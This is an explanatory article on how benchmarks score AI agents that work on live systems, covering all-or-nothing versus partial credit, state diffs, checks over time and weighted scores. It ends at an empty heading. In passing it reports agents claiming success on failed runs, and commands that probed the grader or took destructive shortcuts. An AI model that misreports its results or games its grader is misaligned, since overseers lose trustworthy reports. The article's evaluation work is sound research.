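# Partial credit in benchmarks for AI agents that act on live systems

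## What these benchmarks measure and why they give partial credit

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal. At each step, it runs a command or sends a request to a program, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Some benchmarks test agents on live systems, meaning running software whose contents the agent's actions change. The agent may have to repair a web shop that has started returning errors, or record a sale in a company's customer database and notify the right team. The system is usually a sandboxed copy or a simulation of the software that companies run in production, so the agent's mistakes do no harm.

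Each problem in such a benchmark is a scenario, which consists of a starting state, an instruction and a definition of the correct outcome. A run is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. When the agent stops, a grader (usually an ordinary program, sometimes a second language model) reads the system's final state and compares it with the ground truth, the benchmark author's record of what a correct outcome is. The grader commonly applies several checks, each a yes-or-no test of the final state, such as whether a record exists or a service responds. The completion rate is the share of runs in which every check passes. A partial score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives credit for the part of a scenario the agent achieved. In its simplest form, it is the number of checks passed divided by the total number of checks.

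### Why grading a system differs from grading an answer

When a question calls for a written answer, that answer is the only evidence, and the grader can compare it with a key. An agent's closing message is much weaker evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

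Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested agents on office workflows for Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. The benchmark's grader therefore ignores the agent's reply and checks only the data in the applications.

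Agents can reach the same correct state by different routes, so a grader that requires one sequence of commands will fail good work. A grader that checks the system's state may also credit an agent for things that were already right before it started. *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service benchmark, includes requests that the agent should refuse, where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks.

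The agent may also change things it wasn't asked to change, which an answer key for the requested change will not cover. The system also keeps running after the agent finishes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) counts a repair as successful only if it restores the service, leaves unrelated data alone and survives a restart, so its grader continues to send traffic to the system then.

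### ITBench

In *ITBench*, a benchmark from IBM and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) were among the early researchers to promise partial credit for work on live systems. They presented 94 scenarios: 42 in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping services up; 50 in security compliance; and two in the control of cloud spending, known as FinOps. The version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 has 102.

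Formally, a scenario is a tuple ⟨M, E, T, D⟩:

- M is the metadata: a name, a description, a difficulty level and the ground truth. One scenario, for instance, is a cache failure in the recommendation service of a demonstration web shop.
- E is the environment in which the problem occurs. For the shop this is a Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software that runs and restarts the parts of an application across many machines), together with the monitoring tools that an engineer would use.
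- T is the set of triggering events, such as an alert about a high error rate on one service.
- D is the desired outcome. In an SRE scenario it is to clear T in E, or in plain words to make the alert go away by fixing what caused it.

A program builds the environment, waits until it is up, injects the fault and gives the agent the addresses and credentials. The agent then works until it issues a stop action. ITBench records the final state of the system after each scenario and compares these states with the ground truth once all the runs are over. The ground truth for a diagnosis lists the components involved, the chain along which the fault spread and the conditions of the fault, while for a repair it lists plausible repair actions.

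The mathematics is simple, and slightly at odds with the promise. Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's action. The environment moves from one state to the next by a rule $s_t = g(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and the agent sees only an observation $o_t = h(s_t)$, such as a log or an error count, from which it must guess the rest. If the agent stops at step $t^*$ and the goal state is $s_G$, the quantity to maximise is, in simplified notation, the average over scenarios of

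$$I(s_{t^*} = s_G),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the two states match and 0 otherwise. This is an all-or-nothing rule. A system one setting away from the goal counts for as much as a system that the agent never touched.

Jha and colleagues list automated evaluation "with partial scoring" among their main contributions, and say they want to give builders feedback on the various stages of an agent's reasoning. They give partial credit mostly by scoring each step separately, so an agent that finds the cause of an outage but fails to repair it still earns credit for the diagnosis. A separate metric gives graded credit for a diagnosis close to the true cause. Repair is pass or fail, depending on whether the alert has cleared. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, diagnosed 13.8% of the SRE scenarios and repaired 11.4%. (The first version's abstract gives the diagnosis figure as the share of SRE scenarios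 "resolved"; the ICML abstract gives 11.4%.) The models they tested are long out of date, but the design is still useful for thinking about partial credit.

The cost scenarios do have graded measures of the repair. No model passed the repair step in either of the two scenarios, yet all four scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on closeness to the best achievable memory efficiency, where 1 is optimal. GPT-4o scored lowest. These scores may not mean that the models nearly succeeded, because the system may have been close to the optimum on this measure before they acted. Checking this would require the score of an agent that does nothing.

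### The case for partial credit, and the case against

The usual argument for partial credit is that an all-or-nothing score does not distinguish a near miss from no progress. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators make this case in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop-computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. They argue that pass-or-fail grading worked for the short tasks in their earlier benchmark, but on long tasks it gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and to one that does most of the work but misses a final verification step. They therefore score the final state against an average of 27 checks per task.

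*IDE-Bench* (2026) gives an example from programming, where the grader runs tests on code instead of inspecting a live system. On one task, three models each passed 91.7% of the tests in all five of their attempts but scored 0%.

The completion rate also cannot rank agents if every agent fails every run. In ITBench, no model repaired any of the hard SRE scenarios in ten runs apiece, so the repair score does not show which model came closer on those scenarios.

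Anthropic advises developers to build in partial credit for tasks with several components. It says a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is "meaningfully better" than one that fails immediately. That is surely right for the developer, who has one thing to fix in the first agent and many in the second, but the customer gets no refund from either.

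Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit because, they write, businesses do not want partially completed workflows. Their scenarios run across 47 simulated applications, and an agent earns a positive score only if every check passes.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example in which the agent must mark a deal as won and notify the team that handles customers of that size. The customer's size appears twice in a spreadsheet, once in an outdated row. Three of the six checks forbid messages to the wrong teams. An agent that uses the outdated row notifies a wrong team instead of the right one, but it can still mark the right deal as won and avoid messaging the other two wrong teams. It would then pass half of the checks but still score zero.

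This is a sound account of what a buyer wants, but it doesn't rule out measuring progress. Zapier also computes the fraction of checks passed, which it labels "diagnostic only" and recommends for debugging and training agents. The dispute is therefore only about which number to report as the main result.

Whether a benchmark gives partial credit affects its scores a good deal. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, scores Zapier's private tasks. The firm's headline number is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the task's business rules. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%. Under Zapier's strict rule, the best score of any model in early December 2026 ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

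Other benchmarks combine partial credit with a strict measure of success. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) awards half of the score for progress and the other half only for full completion, while *WebArena-Pro* (2026) uses the strict success rate as its main measure and reports the fraction of checks passed in an appendix. Fu and colleagues agree that a single pass rate doesn't show where agents fail, but they keep pass-or-fail grading. To locate the failures, they vary how much access the agent has and how long the model reasons, and sort the failed runs by cause.

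Whether the completion rate or the partial score is more useful depends on the decision being made. Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs the completion rate, since nobody will be there to finish the job. The partial score is more informative for comparing two versions of a weak agent when both complete almost nothing. On AutomationBench, this comparison depends less on partial credit than it used to. The best completion rate was 9.9% in April 2026, but by December rates were high enough to separate strong models quite well. Partial scores are still needed where scenarios are so long that hardly any run succeeds.

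Unfinished work on a live system can be worse than no work at all, but both arguments tend to rest on the assumption that it is harmless and has either a fraction of the value of finished work or none.

### An example: replacing a leaked password

Suppose the password a web service uses to log in to its database has leaked, and an agent must replace it. The service reads the password from its configuration and goes down as soon as the database rejects it. At the end, the grader makes four checks, each worth a quarter of the score. Here are four invented runs.

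- Run A: the agent does nothing.
- Run B: the agent changes the password in the database and stops there.
- Run C: the agent changes the password in the database and in the configuration, and gets the service running on it, but forgets to close the ticket that requested the work.
- Run D: the agent does the whole job and, along the way, deletes a database account that belongs to another team.

| Check | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
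|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database accepts only the new password | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The service's configuration holds the new password | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The service is healthy | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The ticket is closed | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Partial score | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| All-or-nothing score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Run C is the strongest case for partial credit. The leak is closed and the service is up, but the all-or-nothing rule scores the run no higher than Run A.

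Runs A and B are harder to compare. Both earn a quarter, but Run A earns it for a service that was healthy before the agent started, and the leaked password still works. Run B made progress by making the leaked password useless, but it also did damage, because the service is now down. A security officer might prefer B, while the manager of the web shop would certainly prefer A. The equal scores don't show which run is better, because the scoring weights the four checks equally and treats them as independent.

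Run D gets full marks under both rules because none of the four checks covers the deleted account. The deletion is a side effect, a change to the system that the task did not call for. A fifth check, that all other accounts still exist, would have caught it, but the benchmark's author would have had to anticipate this kind of side effect.

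## Comparing the final state with the ground truth

The four checks in the password example are one way to write down a correct outcome. A benchmark author could instead store a complete copy of the system as it should look afterwards, or several such copies. A list of checks allows partial credit based on the fraction of checks passed, while a stored copy gives only a match or a mismatch unless the author also defines what counts as close.

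### One state, several states or a list of checks

Write $x$ for the final state and $\mathcal{G}$ for all the states that the author would accept. The agent succeeds if $x$ is in $\mathcal{G}$. Authors specify $\mathcal{G}$ in three ways:

- as one exact target state, $\mathcal{G} = \{g\}$;
- as an explicit set of acceptable states, $\mathcal{G} = \{g_1, \dots, g_n\}$;
- as a list of checks, $\mathcal{G} = \{x : c_1(x) = \dots = c_m(x) = 1\}$, where $c_i(x)$ is 1 if the state passes check $i$ and 0 if it does not.

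An exact target suits tasks whose instructions determine every value that may change. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes how the grader in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares the database of a simulated shop or airline with an annotated goal state. If a customer wants to move one booking to a particular flight, only one final database is correct, and the task's author can create it by carrying out the request once and saving the result. A grader that compares the whole database also fails an agent that cancels someone else's booking along the way. But it fails agents for harmless differences too, such as wording a note differently from the one in the goal state.

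A set of acceptable final states suits tasks with a few right answers. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has 693 tasks, most of them for agents that assist someone wearing a camera, such as smart glasses. The agent sees video of what the wearer is doing and works on local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. It may have to add the tortillas the wearer is using to a shopping cart. More than one cart can be right because shops sell the same product in different packs.

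The grader therefore normalises the state before comparing it. It keeps the selected items, their quantities and any required fields. It ignores the order in which the page displays them, and it converts equivalent packs into the units that the wearer requested. If $N(x)$ is the normalised form of state $x$, and $x_T$ is the state when the run ends, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(x_T) \in \{N(g_1), \dots, N(g_n)\}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

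A run succeeds if its final state matches any one of the goals. Two packs of eight tortillas can match a goal of one pack of sixteen if the author has registered them as equivalent. A cart with the right tortillas and an unwanted jar of salsa matches no goal, so the run fails.

The goals can change during a run. In one task, the wearer asks for tortillas and later requests a spread as well, so a cart with only tortillas is no longer correct. The grader uses only the goals that hold at the end, so an agent that waits for the second request earns the same credit as one that acts at once and corrects the cart later.

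Listing every right answer is laborious, and authors miss some. Chen and colleagues had a separate coding agent solve each task before it saw the proposed answers, so that it could find alternatives. Two human reviewers also examined 40 of the tasks. Both accepted 36 of them (90%), and at least one objected to each of the other four. Some of these objections may not have concerned the answers, since the reviewers also judged whether the video supported the request.

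A list of checks suits tasks with too many right outcomes to write down. An engineer can restore a broken web shop in countless ways, and most of what is in the cluster afterwards has no bearing on whether the shop works, so the author tests only what matters. The risk is that the checks accept bad work the author did not foresee, whereas an exact target rejects unforeseen good work. In the password example, run D deleted another team's account and still got full marks.

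If a grader gave partial credit by counting the fields that match an exact target, an agent that did nothing would score close to 1, because a company's database has thousands of fields and a typical task changes two or three of them. To give sensible partial credit, the grader has to look at what changed.

### Agent-Diff step by step

Agent-Diff compares the final state with the ground truth. It has 224 tasks on replicas of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes short programs that send requests as if to the real services, and the sandbox redirects these requests to the replicas.

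1. The benchmark seeds an isolated copy. Every run gets its own set of database tables, filled from a template, so all runs of a task start from the same state and parallel runs cannot interfere with one another.
2. It takes a snapshot of the tables before the agent starts and another after the agent stops.
3. It computes the state diff by primary key, the identifier that stays with a row when the rest of the row changes.
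4. It drops ignored fields, such as the time of the last update, which the software changes by itself.
5. It tests each assertion, which is Agent-Diff's word for a check, against the remaining changes.

Let $\mathrm{pk}(x)$ be the primary key of row $x$, and let $\mathrm{pk}(T)$ be all the keys in table $T$. The state diff has three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \{x \in T_{\text{after}} : \mathrm{pk}(x) \notin \mathrm{pk}(T_{\text{before}})\}$$

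$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = \{x \in T_{\text{before}} : \mathrm{pk}(x) \notin \mathrm{pk}(T_{\text{after}})\}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : \mathrm{pk}(x) = \mathrm{pk}(x'),\ x \neq x'\}$$

Here $x$ is the old version of a modified row and $x'$ the new one. Pysklo and colleagues write the additions and deletions more simply, as the difference between the two snapshots. This difference has to be based on the rows' keys, because comparing whole rows would count an edited row three times, as an addition, a deletion and a modification.

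An assertion has four parts. `diff_type` is the type of row to check (added, deleted or updated). `entity` is the table. `where` sets conditions on the fields, such as that a title equals or contains a certain text. `expected_count` is the number of rows that should match. Language models drafted the assertions together with the tasks, and human reviewers then confirmed that an agent could carry out each task in the sandbox.

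One task involves two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other one and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The diff of a correct run would contain one deleted file and one file with a new tag. Grading doesn't require knowing how the agent searched for the files or how many attempts it made.

The diff captures only changes to data stored in the tables. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, analytics and caching out of the replicas because, they argue, the agent cannot see them and they do not matter for the evaluation. That is reasonable for most of their tasks. In a real company, though, an agent that invites forty people to the wrong meeting also sends forty emails, and deleting the meeting does not unsend them.

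### The password example as assertions

Suppose the instruction gives the new password, N, and the whole system is stored in four tables with readable columns. The four checks could then take this form, ignoring the time of the last update in every table.

| Check | diff_type | entity | where | expected_count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database accepts only the new password | updated | db_accounts | name = shop, password = N | 1 |
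| The service's configuration holds the new password | updated | service_config | service = shop, db_password = N | 1 |
| The service is healthy | updated | services | name = shop, status = down | 0 |
| The ticket is closed | updated | tickets | id = 4127, status = closed | 1 |

Run A, in which the agent does nothing, has an empty diff. It passes only the assertion about health. The diff of Run B has two entries, a new password in the database and a service that has gone from healthy to down, so it passes only the first assertion. Run C passes three and Run D all four, which gives the same fractions as before. (Agent-Diff also has a rule against changes that no assertion explains, and Run D would fail under it.)

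The assertion about health has to be negative because a diff contains only changes and the service was already healthy. The author can only require that no row show the service going down, and an empty diff satisfies that.

The format also needs a fixed value to compare with, and there is none if the agent may choose its own password. The database and the configuration then only have to agree, but a condition on a single field cannot express that. A real database also stores passwords in scrambled form, so the two values could not be compared directly. The simplest check would be to start the service and see whether it can log in.

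### Testing what a network does

The same reasoning applies to computer networks. Engineers can produce the same routes with different commands, so a reference configuration, the text that tells each router what to do, is only one of many right answers. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents had to change how traffic flows through emulated networks of several routers running the router makers' own software.

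A matching command may also have no effect. In *NetAgentBench*, a similar benchmark, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) give the example of a command that switches on OSPF, a protocol routers use to learn about one another's links, for one network port. The command is valid but fails if the port has no address yet. They also worry that model developers may train on a benchmark's reference configurations once these are published.

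NetConfArena tests how the network behaves after the agent submits its work. The grader runs a diagnostic command, such as one that lists the routes, on an emulated router and checks whether the output meets a fixed condition, for example that traffic for a certain network leaves through a certain port. A language model split each request into parts and drafted a test for every part, and human reviewers inspected the drafts. The agent can run diagnostic commands while it works, but it never sees the tests. To make sure that a correct solution would pass, Liu and colleagues applied the reference configuration in the emulator and ran the tests on the result.

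For contrast, they kept the comparison of configuration text. They measured it with F1, which combines the share of the agent's changes that are in the reference and the share of the reference that is in the agent's changes. Across 480 tasks, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on had similar F1 scores, 0.684 and 0.692. However, Qwen3-32B passed every test on only 23.3% of the tasks, compared with 73.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

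The weakest setting had the lowest F1 and the strongest had the highest, so F1 carries some information, but it is a poor indicator of whether the network works. For example, switching on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning lowered its F1 slightly, from 0.759 to 0.739, but raised its pass rate from 65.6% to 79.4%.

Tests of behaviour are still a list of checks, so they can miss problems that no check covers. NetConfArena tests for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could therefore pass every test and still cut off some other part of the network.

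### Outcome, report and action log

An agent's closing report is easy to collect, but the false claims of success on AutomationBench show that it is poor evidence. Agent-Diff describes a similar case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files into a "hub" in Box, using API commands that Box introduced in 2025. Without documentation, it tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported that it had finished.

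The action log is better evidence, because the sandbox records it and the agent cannot embellish it. Some benchmarks grade the log by comparing the agent's requests with an expected sequence. Pysklo and colleagues object that this method fails agents that take a different but equally good route, and that a request can look correct without making the intended change. Both objections seem right insofar as someone wants the change and does not care how the agent makes it.

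Some tasks, however, should leave the state unchanged. If a manager asks how many tickets are open, the right final state is the starting state, but an agent that gives a wrong number or no number also leaves the system in that state. Comparing states can cover a message sent in Slack, which Agent-Diff stores as a row in its tables, but not what an agent tells the user in conversation.

Reading a file does not change the state either. In the task about Argentina, an agent could guess from the file's name that the tag belongs there and never open the file, and the final state would be the same. It would also be the same if the agent had read a colleague's private files on the way. Chen and colleagues describe a related limit in EgoUseBench. In some tasks, the later video only confirms a choice the agent has already made, so the right item in the cart does not prove that the agent took that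 video into account.

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, argues that a grader should therefore also score the evidence path, meaning what the agent searched, opened and cited. In his main example, the agent must say whether Morgan could have known that the customer Acme was likely to leave, given only what she had access to on 5 March. A report dated 12 March lists Acme as a risk. An agent that answers "yes" on the basis of this report has relied on evidence Morgan could not have seen. Flynt calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but the agent reached it using evidence that the task ruled out.

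In another of his examples, an agent searches only the ticket tracker and then says nobody wrote a review of an incident. The statement may be true, but the agent has no good grounds for it. In one case study, two language models acting as judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher. The log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on, and GroundEval scored it zero.

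GroundEval avoids the objection to matching logs because it does not prescribe a sequence of actions. A contract states what the agent must check, which documents are off limits and which date applies. The software drafts the contract from a recorded run, and a person corrects it. A program then scores the answer and the path separately and takes a weighted average. For questions about whether something never happened, the default weights are 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the path, so an agent that correctly says "no" without looking anywhere could get 0.3, while one that looks everywhere it should but answers wrongly could get 0.7. A further factor lowers the score if the agent breaks the access rules.

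Whether that ranking is right depends on who is judging. An auditor may prefer the agent that looked, because its method will work next time, while someone who needs the answer today will prefer the agent that happened to be right. Flynt's argument is strongest where the agent's steps are part of the task, as when some records are confidential or the agent must search before saying that something does not exist. It is weaker for repairs, because few people will mind which logs the agent read first if the service is up and nothing else was damaged.

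A benchmark can also keep the two kinds of evidence separate. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of infrastructure repairs, scores the state that the agent leaves, and a language model then reviews the recorded commands for dangerous ones. The review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grader. Gao and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, but they take damage as established if a test finds that data has gone missing.

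### When the state is final

A simulated shop's database does not change after the agent stops, so the grader can read it at any time. A cluster of running services keeps changing, and the result may depend on when the grader checks it.

ITBench counts a cleared alert as a repair. In its scenario 15, the checkout and email services of the demonstration web shop triggered alerts for high error rates because a fault was corrupting the HTTP requests between services. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B blamed a memory limit instead. It saw that the email service had only one replica, or running copy, and added a second, and the alert cleared. Jha and colleagues say that the agent had in effect bypassed the fault. In the real incidents they analysed, engineers also sometimes restored a service without learning why it had failed.

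For the shop's customers this is a repair, so giving the agent no credit would be odd. But the agent did not remove the fault, and the alert alone is not enough to tell whether the repair will last. ITBench scores the diagnosis separately, so it at least records the mistake there.

Jha and colleagues warn that fluctuations in a live system can also make an alert seem to clear for a while. They gave their agent a tool that pauses for some seconds so that it can look again, which keeps a careful agent from stopping too soon. The grader needs a similar precaution, or it will give credit when an alert has cleared only by chance.

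How long to wait depends on the system. After a change to a network, the routers need time to exchange information and settle on new routes. NetAgentBench treats the network as pending during this time. It accepts a final state only if every required property holds and the network has settled, and it records an error if the network takes too long. Formally, if $P$ is the list of required properties, the acceptable states are

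$$F = \{s \in S : p(s) = \text{true for all } p \in P, \text{ and } \text{converged}_s = \text{true}\}.$$

Twabi and colleagues also have to decide when two network states count as the same, since packet counters and timers change constantly. They treat two states as the same if every available read command gives the same output for both, with counters and timers reduced to a few categories. This serves roughly the same purpose as ignoring fields in Agent-Diff's tables.

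NetAgentBench then runs the agent's configuration commands a second time, starting from the final state, and tests the properties again. In one example, the commands first stop a router from looking for neighbours on any of its ports, then make an exception for the port it needs. This works on a fresh router, but on one already in use, the first command may briefly cut contact with its neighbours. A solution that works only once is a poor one because administrators reapply configurations, for instance to undo accidental changes.

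#### Load, restarts and cleanup

InfraBench goes further and spreads its tests over the life of a repair, in four stages called gates. Gao and colleagues do not set the whole score to zero when an agent fails at one gate.

- The immediate tests compare the system before and after, to see whether the agent reached the objective.
- The live tests keep a workload running or probe the service at intervals, to catch a repair that slowly degrades.
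- The restart tests restart the service or machine and look at whether the configuration and the data are still right.
- The decommissioning tests look for leftovers, such as temporary resources or an incident record that is still open.

Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each task, and grouped the tests by purpose for the analysis. Agents passed 91.5% of the tests that checked whether the repair worked and 80.9% of those that checked whether it lasted. They passed only 38.9% of the cleanup tests, and all 18 combinations left something behind.

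Not every task has every kind of test, so these percentages do not follow a single group of repairs from stage to stage, and the low figure for cleanup partly reflects which tasks test for it. Twelve tasks is also a very small sample. Even so, a benchmark with only the immediate tests would have reported only the 91.5%. The best average on the combined score, a weighted fraction of tests passed, was 89.2%, while the strongest combination completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

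In the password example, Run C would do well at the earlier stages because the service is up and, with the new password in the configuration, should survive a restart. It would fail at the last stage because the ticket is still open, the kind of leftover that most agents in InfraBench missed. The first check would catch Run B's failure, since the service is already down. A failure would be harder to detect if a run changed the password in the running service's memory but not in the configuration. That run would pass every immediate test, but the shop would go down at the next restart.

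#### Operation without an end

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has no single final state. An agent manages a running application for about an hour and a half. The benchmark injects around sixty faults during the first hour, with about six active at a time on average, and wakes the agent every two minutes. The agent has to work out from the alerts that a fault has begun.

The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so the grader must separate the agent's repairs from the benchmark's own cleanup. A repair counts only if the agent acts on an affected service while the fault is active and the test for the fault's symptom then turns healthy and stays healthy. If the symptom never appeared, the grader checks whether the agent corrected the faulty component. In a worked example, an agent restarts a service, and the symptom disappears but returns before the benchmark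 removes the fault. The agent gets no credit, though a grader that checked only once, just after the restart, would have passed it.

"Stays healthy" can refer to a short period. In one successful repair, the agent returned a service to its previous version at minute 65. The symptom was gone by minute 70, and the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72. The repair had to hold for only about two minutes, which is a weak test of whether it would have lasted.

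The deadline, however, is severe. In another run with the same type of fault, Claude Code, a coding agent, tried three fixes that failed before it found the right one at minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair could take effect, so the attempt counts the same as no attempt. The best method, a fixed set of rules with no language model, repaired 2.4% of the faults in time. The low figures reflect the deadline and the number of simultaneous faults as well as the agents' skill. The models were Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 per run, and stronger models might do much better.

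SRE-Marathon gives partial credit. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for grouping the fault's alerts into an incident, another third for then naming the right service and component, and the last third for the repair. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it for steps before the repair.

Because the system runs throughout, Tian and colleagues can also measure what users went through in the meantime. At time $t$, let $e(t)$ be the fraction of requests that fail, $\ell(t)$ the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds and $q(t)$ the number of requests per second. The total degradation is

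$$D = \int \min\{1,\ e(t) + \ell(t)\}\, q(t)\, dt,$$

which is roughly the number of requests that went badly. They divide it by the degradation in a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100% means that users would have been better off without the agent. One method that drew up a single repair plan at each turn reached 150.5% with Kimi K2.5, although it had correctly located about 40% of the faults. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method came out at 93.5%.

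These figures could not have been derived from the final state. In the password example, Run C must have taken the service down between the database change and the configuration change. The service was healthy in both snapshots, so neither the four checks nor the state diff shows the outage, whether it lasted two seconds or twenty minutes.

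## Turning several checks into one score

After the grader has run its checks, a rule combines the results into one number. The choice of rule can greatly affect the score.

### Rules for a single scenario

As before, $c_i$ is the result of check $i$ out of $m$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The all-or-nothing score is the product of the results, so a single failure makes it zero. The fraction of checks passed is their average:

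$$S_{\text{full}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad S_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i.$$

Run C in the password example, which leaves only the ticket undone, gets 0 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second.

If some checks matter more than others, the author can give each one a weight $w_i$:

$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Run C misses only the ticket, so its score is 1 minus the ticket's share of the total weight. That is again 0.75 with equal weights, 0.9 if each of the other checks weighs three times as much as the ticket, and 0.5 if the ticket weighs three times as much as each of the others.

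*ClawMark* (2026) uses the weighted fraction. It is a benchmark of 100 office tasks that unfold over two to six simulated working days, and each task has between 6 and 29 checks. Of the 1,537 checks in total, 55 are "red lines" that forbid serious breaches of the rules. These have high weights but go into the same sum as the others. In one run, Kimi K2.5 approved a car-insurance claim a day before the technical report arrived. It scored 48.8% on that task, and would have scored 58.1% if it had waited. The red line had a weight of 2, so the weights for the whole task must add up to about 21.5. The premature approval therefore cost the agent no more than two oversights of weight 1 would have. (A gate would have cost it the whole score.)

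ClawMark also reports the completion rate. It recommends the weighted score for ranking models when tasks have different numbers of checks, and the completion rate for judging whether an agent can do the whole job. With the completion rate, however, one badly written check can turn a good run into a failure. Of the top two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the higher weighted score, 75.8 to Claude Opus 4.6's 74.6, but Opus has the higher completion rate, 20% to 14%. The 1.2-point gap in weighted scores is too small to mean much, since GPT-5.4's score varied by 1.0 points over three repetitions of the benchmark and Kimi K2.6's by 2.8.

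Newer models can switch rank in the same way. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave agents 25 banking tasks to complete without further user input, with eight attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 to 0.438) but completed fewer runs (38.5% to 42.0%). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 of its 200 runs and Opus in only four, and these runs averaged about 0.9 for both models. Most of the other unfinished runs scored zero because they failed a mandatory requirement. The confidence intervals for the two averages overlap widely, so this reversal may also be due to chance.

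Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted a single number that would credit progress but still strongly reward finishing. Their tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each check is worth a number of points. With half of the score for progress and half for completion, the formula is

$$S = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}.$$

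Run C gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.375. In an example from the paper, an agent moves a project's unfinished issues to the next work cycle and notifies the people responsible. It downloads the project's code but fails to measure how much of it the tests cover and never writes the report. It earns four of the eight points, so it scores 0.25.

Under this rule, the last check adds far more to the score than any other. As an agent passes the four password checks, its score rises from 0 to 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and then 1, whichever check comes last. The formula also makes published scores harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. That means it earned an average of about 48% of the points per task, and about 26% on the tasks it did not finish.

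### Checks in groups

A long scenario usually has distinct parts, and its author may want to score each part before combining the scores. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) does this in KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic on the web and then produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office software. Each task has four to nine checkpoints, which here means groups of checks. For a slide deck, one checkpoint might be the title slide, with separate checks for the colour of the text and the presenter's name.

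Suppose a task has $C$ checkpoints, and the agent passes $k_j$ of the $S_j$ checks in checkpoint $j$. The three partial scores are

$$\text{ASC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} I(k_j = S_j), \qquad \text{ACF} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{k_j}{S_j}, \qquad \text{SF} = \frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}.$$

ASC (average successful checkpoints) credits a checkpoint only if the agent passes every check in it. ACF (average checkpoint fraction) gives partial credit within each checkpoint and weights all checkpoints equally. SF (step fraction) is the fraction of all checks passed, regardless of checkpoint.

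In the password example, the first three checks concern the repair, so they can form one group, and the ticket check can form another. Run B, which changes the password only in the database and takes the service down, serves as a comparison.

| Measure | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| ACF | (1/3 + 0/1)/2 = 0.17 | (3/3 + 0/1)/2 = 0.5 |
| SF | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

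The ticket is alone in its group, so it counts for half of ASC and ACF but only a quarter of SF. If it were in the same group as the repair, Run C's ASC would drop to 0.

Gill and colleagues list SF as the loosest of the three scores, but it can be lower than ACF. The best agent they tested, Perplexity's Comet browser, averaged 35.4% on ASC, 70.0% on ACF and 64.7% on SF. The gap between ACF and SF suggests that it did worse in checkpoints with many checks. It completed only 2.7% of the tasks. One of its slide decks scored 0.54 on ACF and 0.59 on SF, although Gill and colleagues judged the deck practically unusable because its layout was so messy. Its ASC of 0.14, or one checkpoint in seven, better reflected the deck's quality.

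### Critical and non-critical checks

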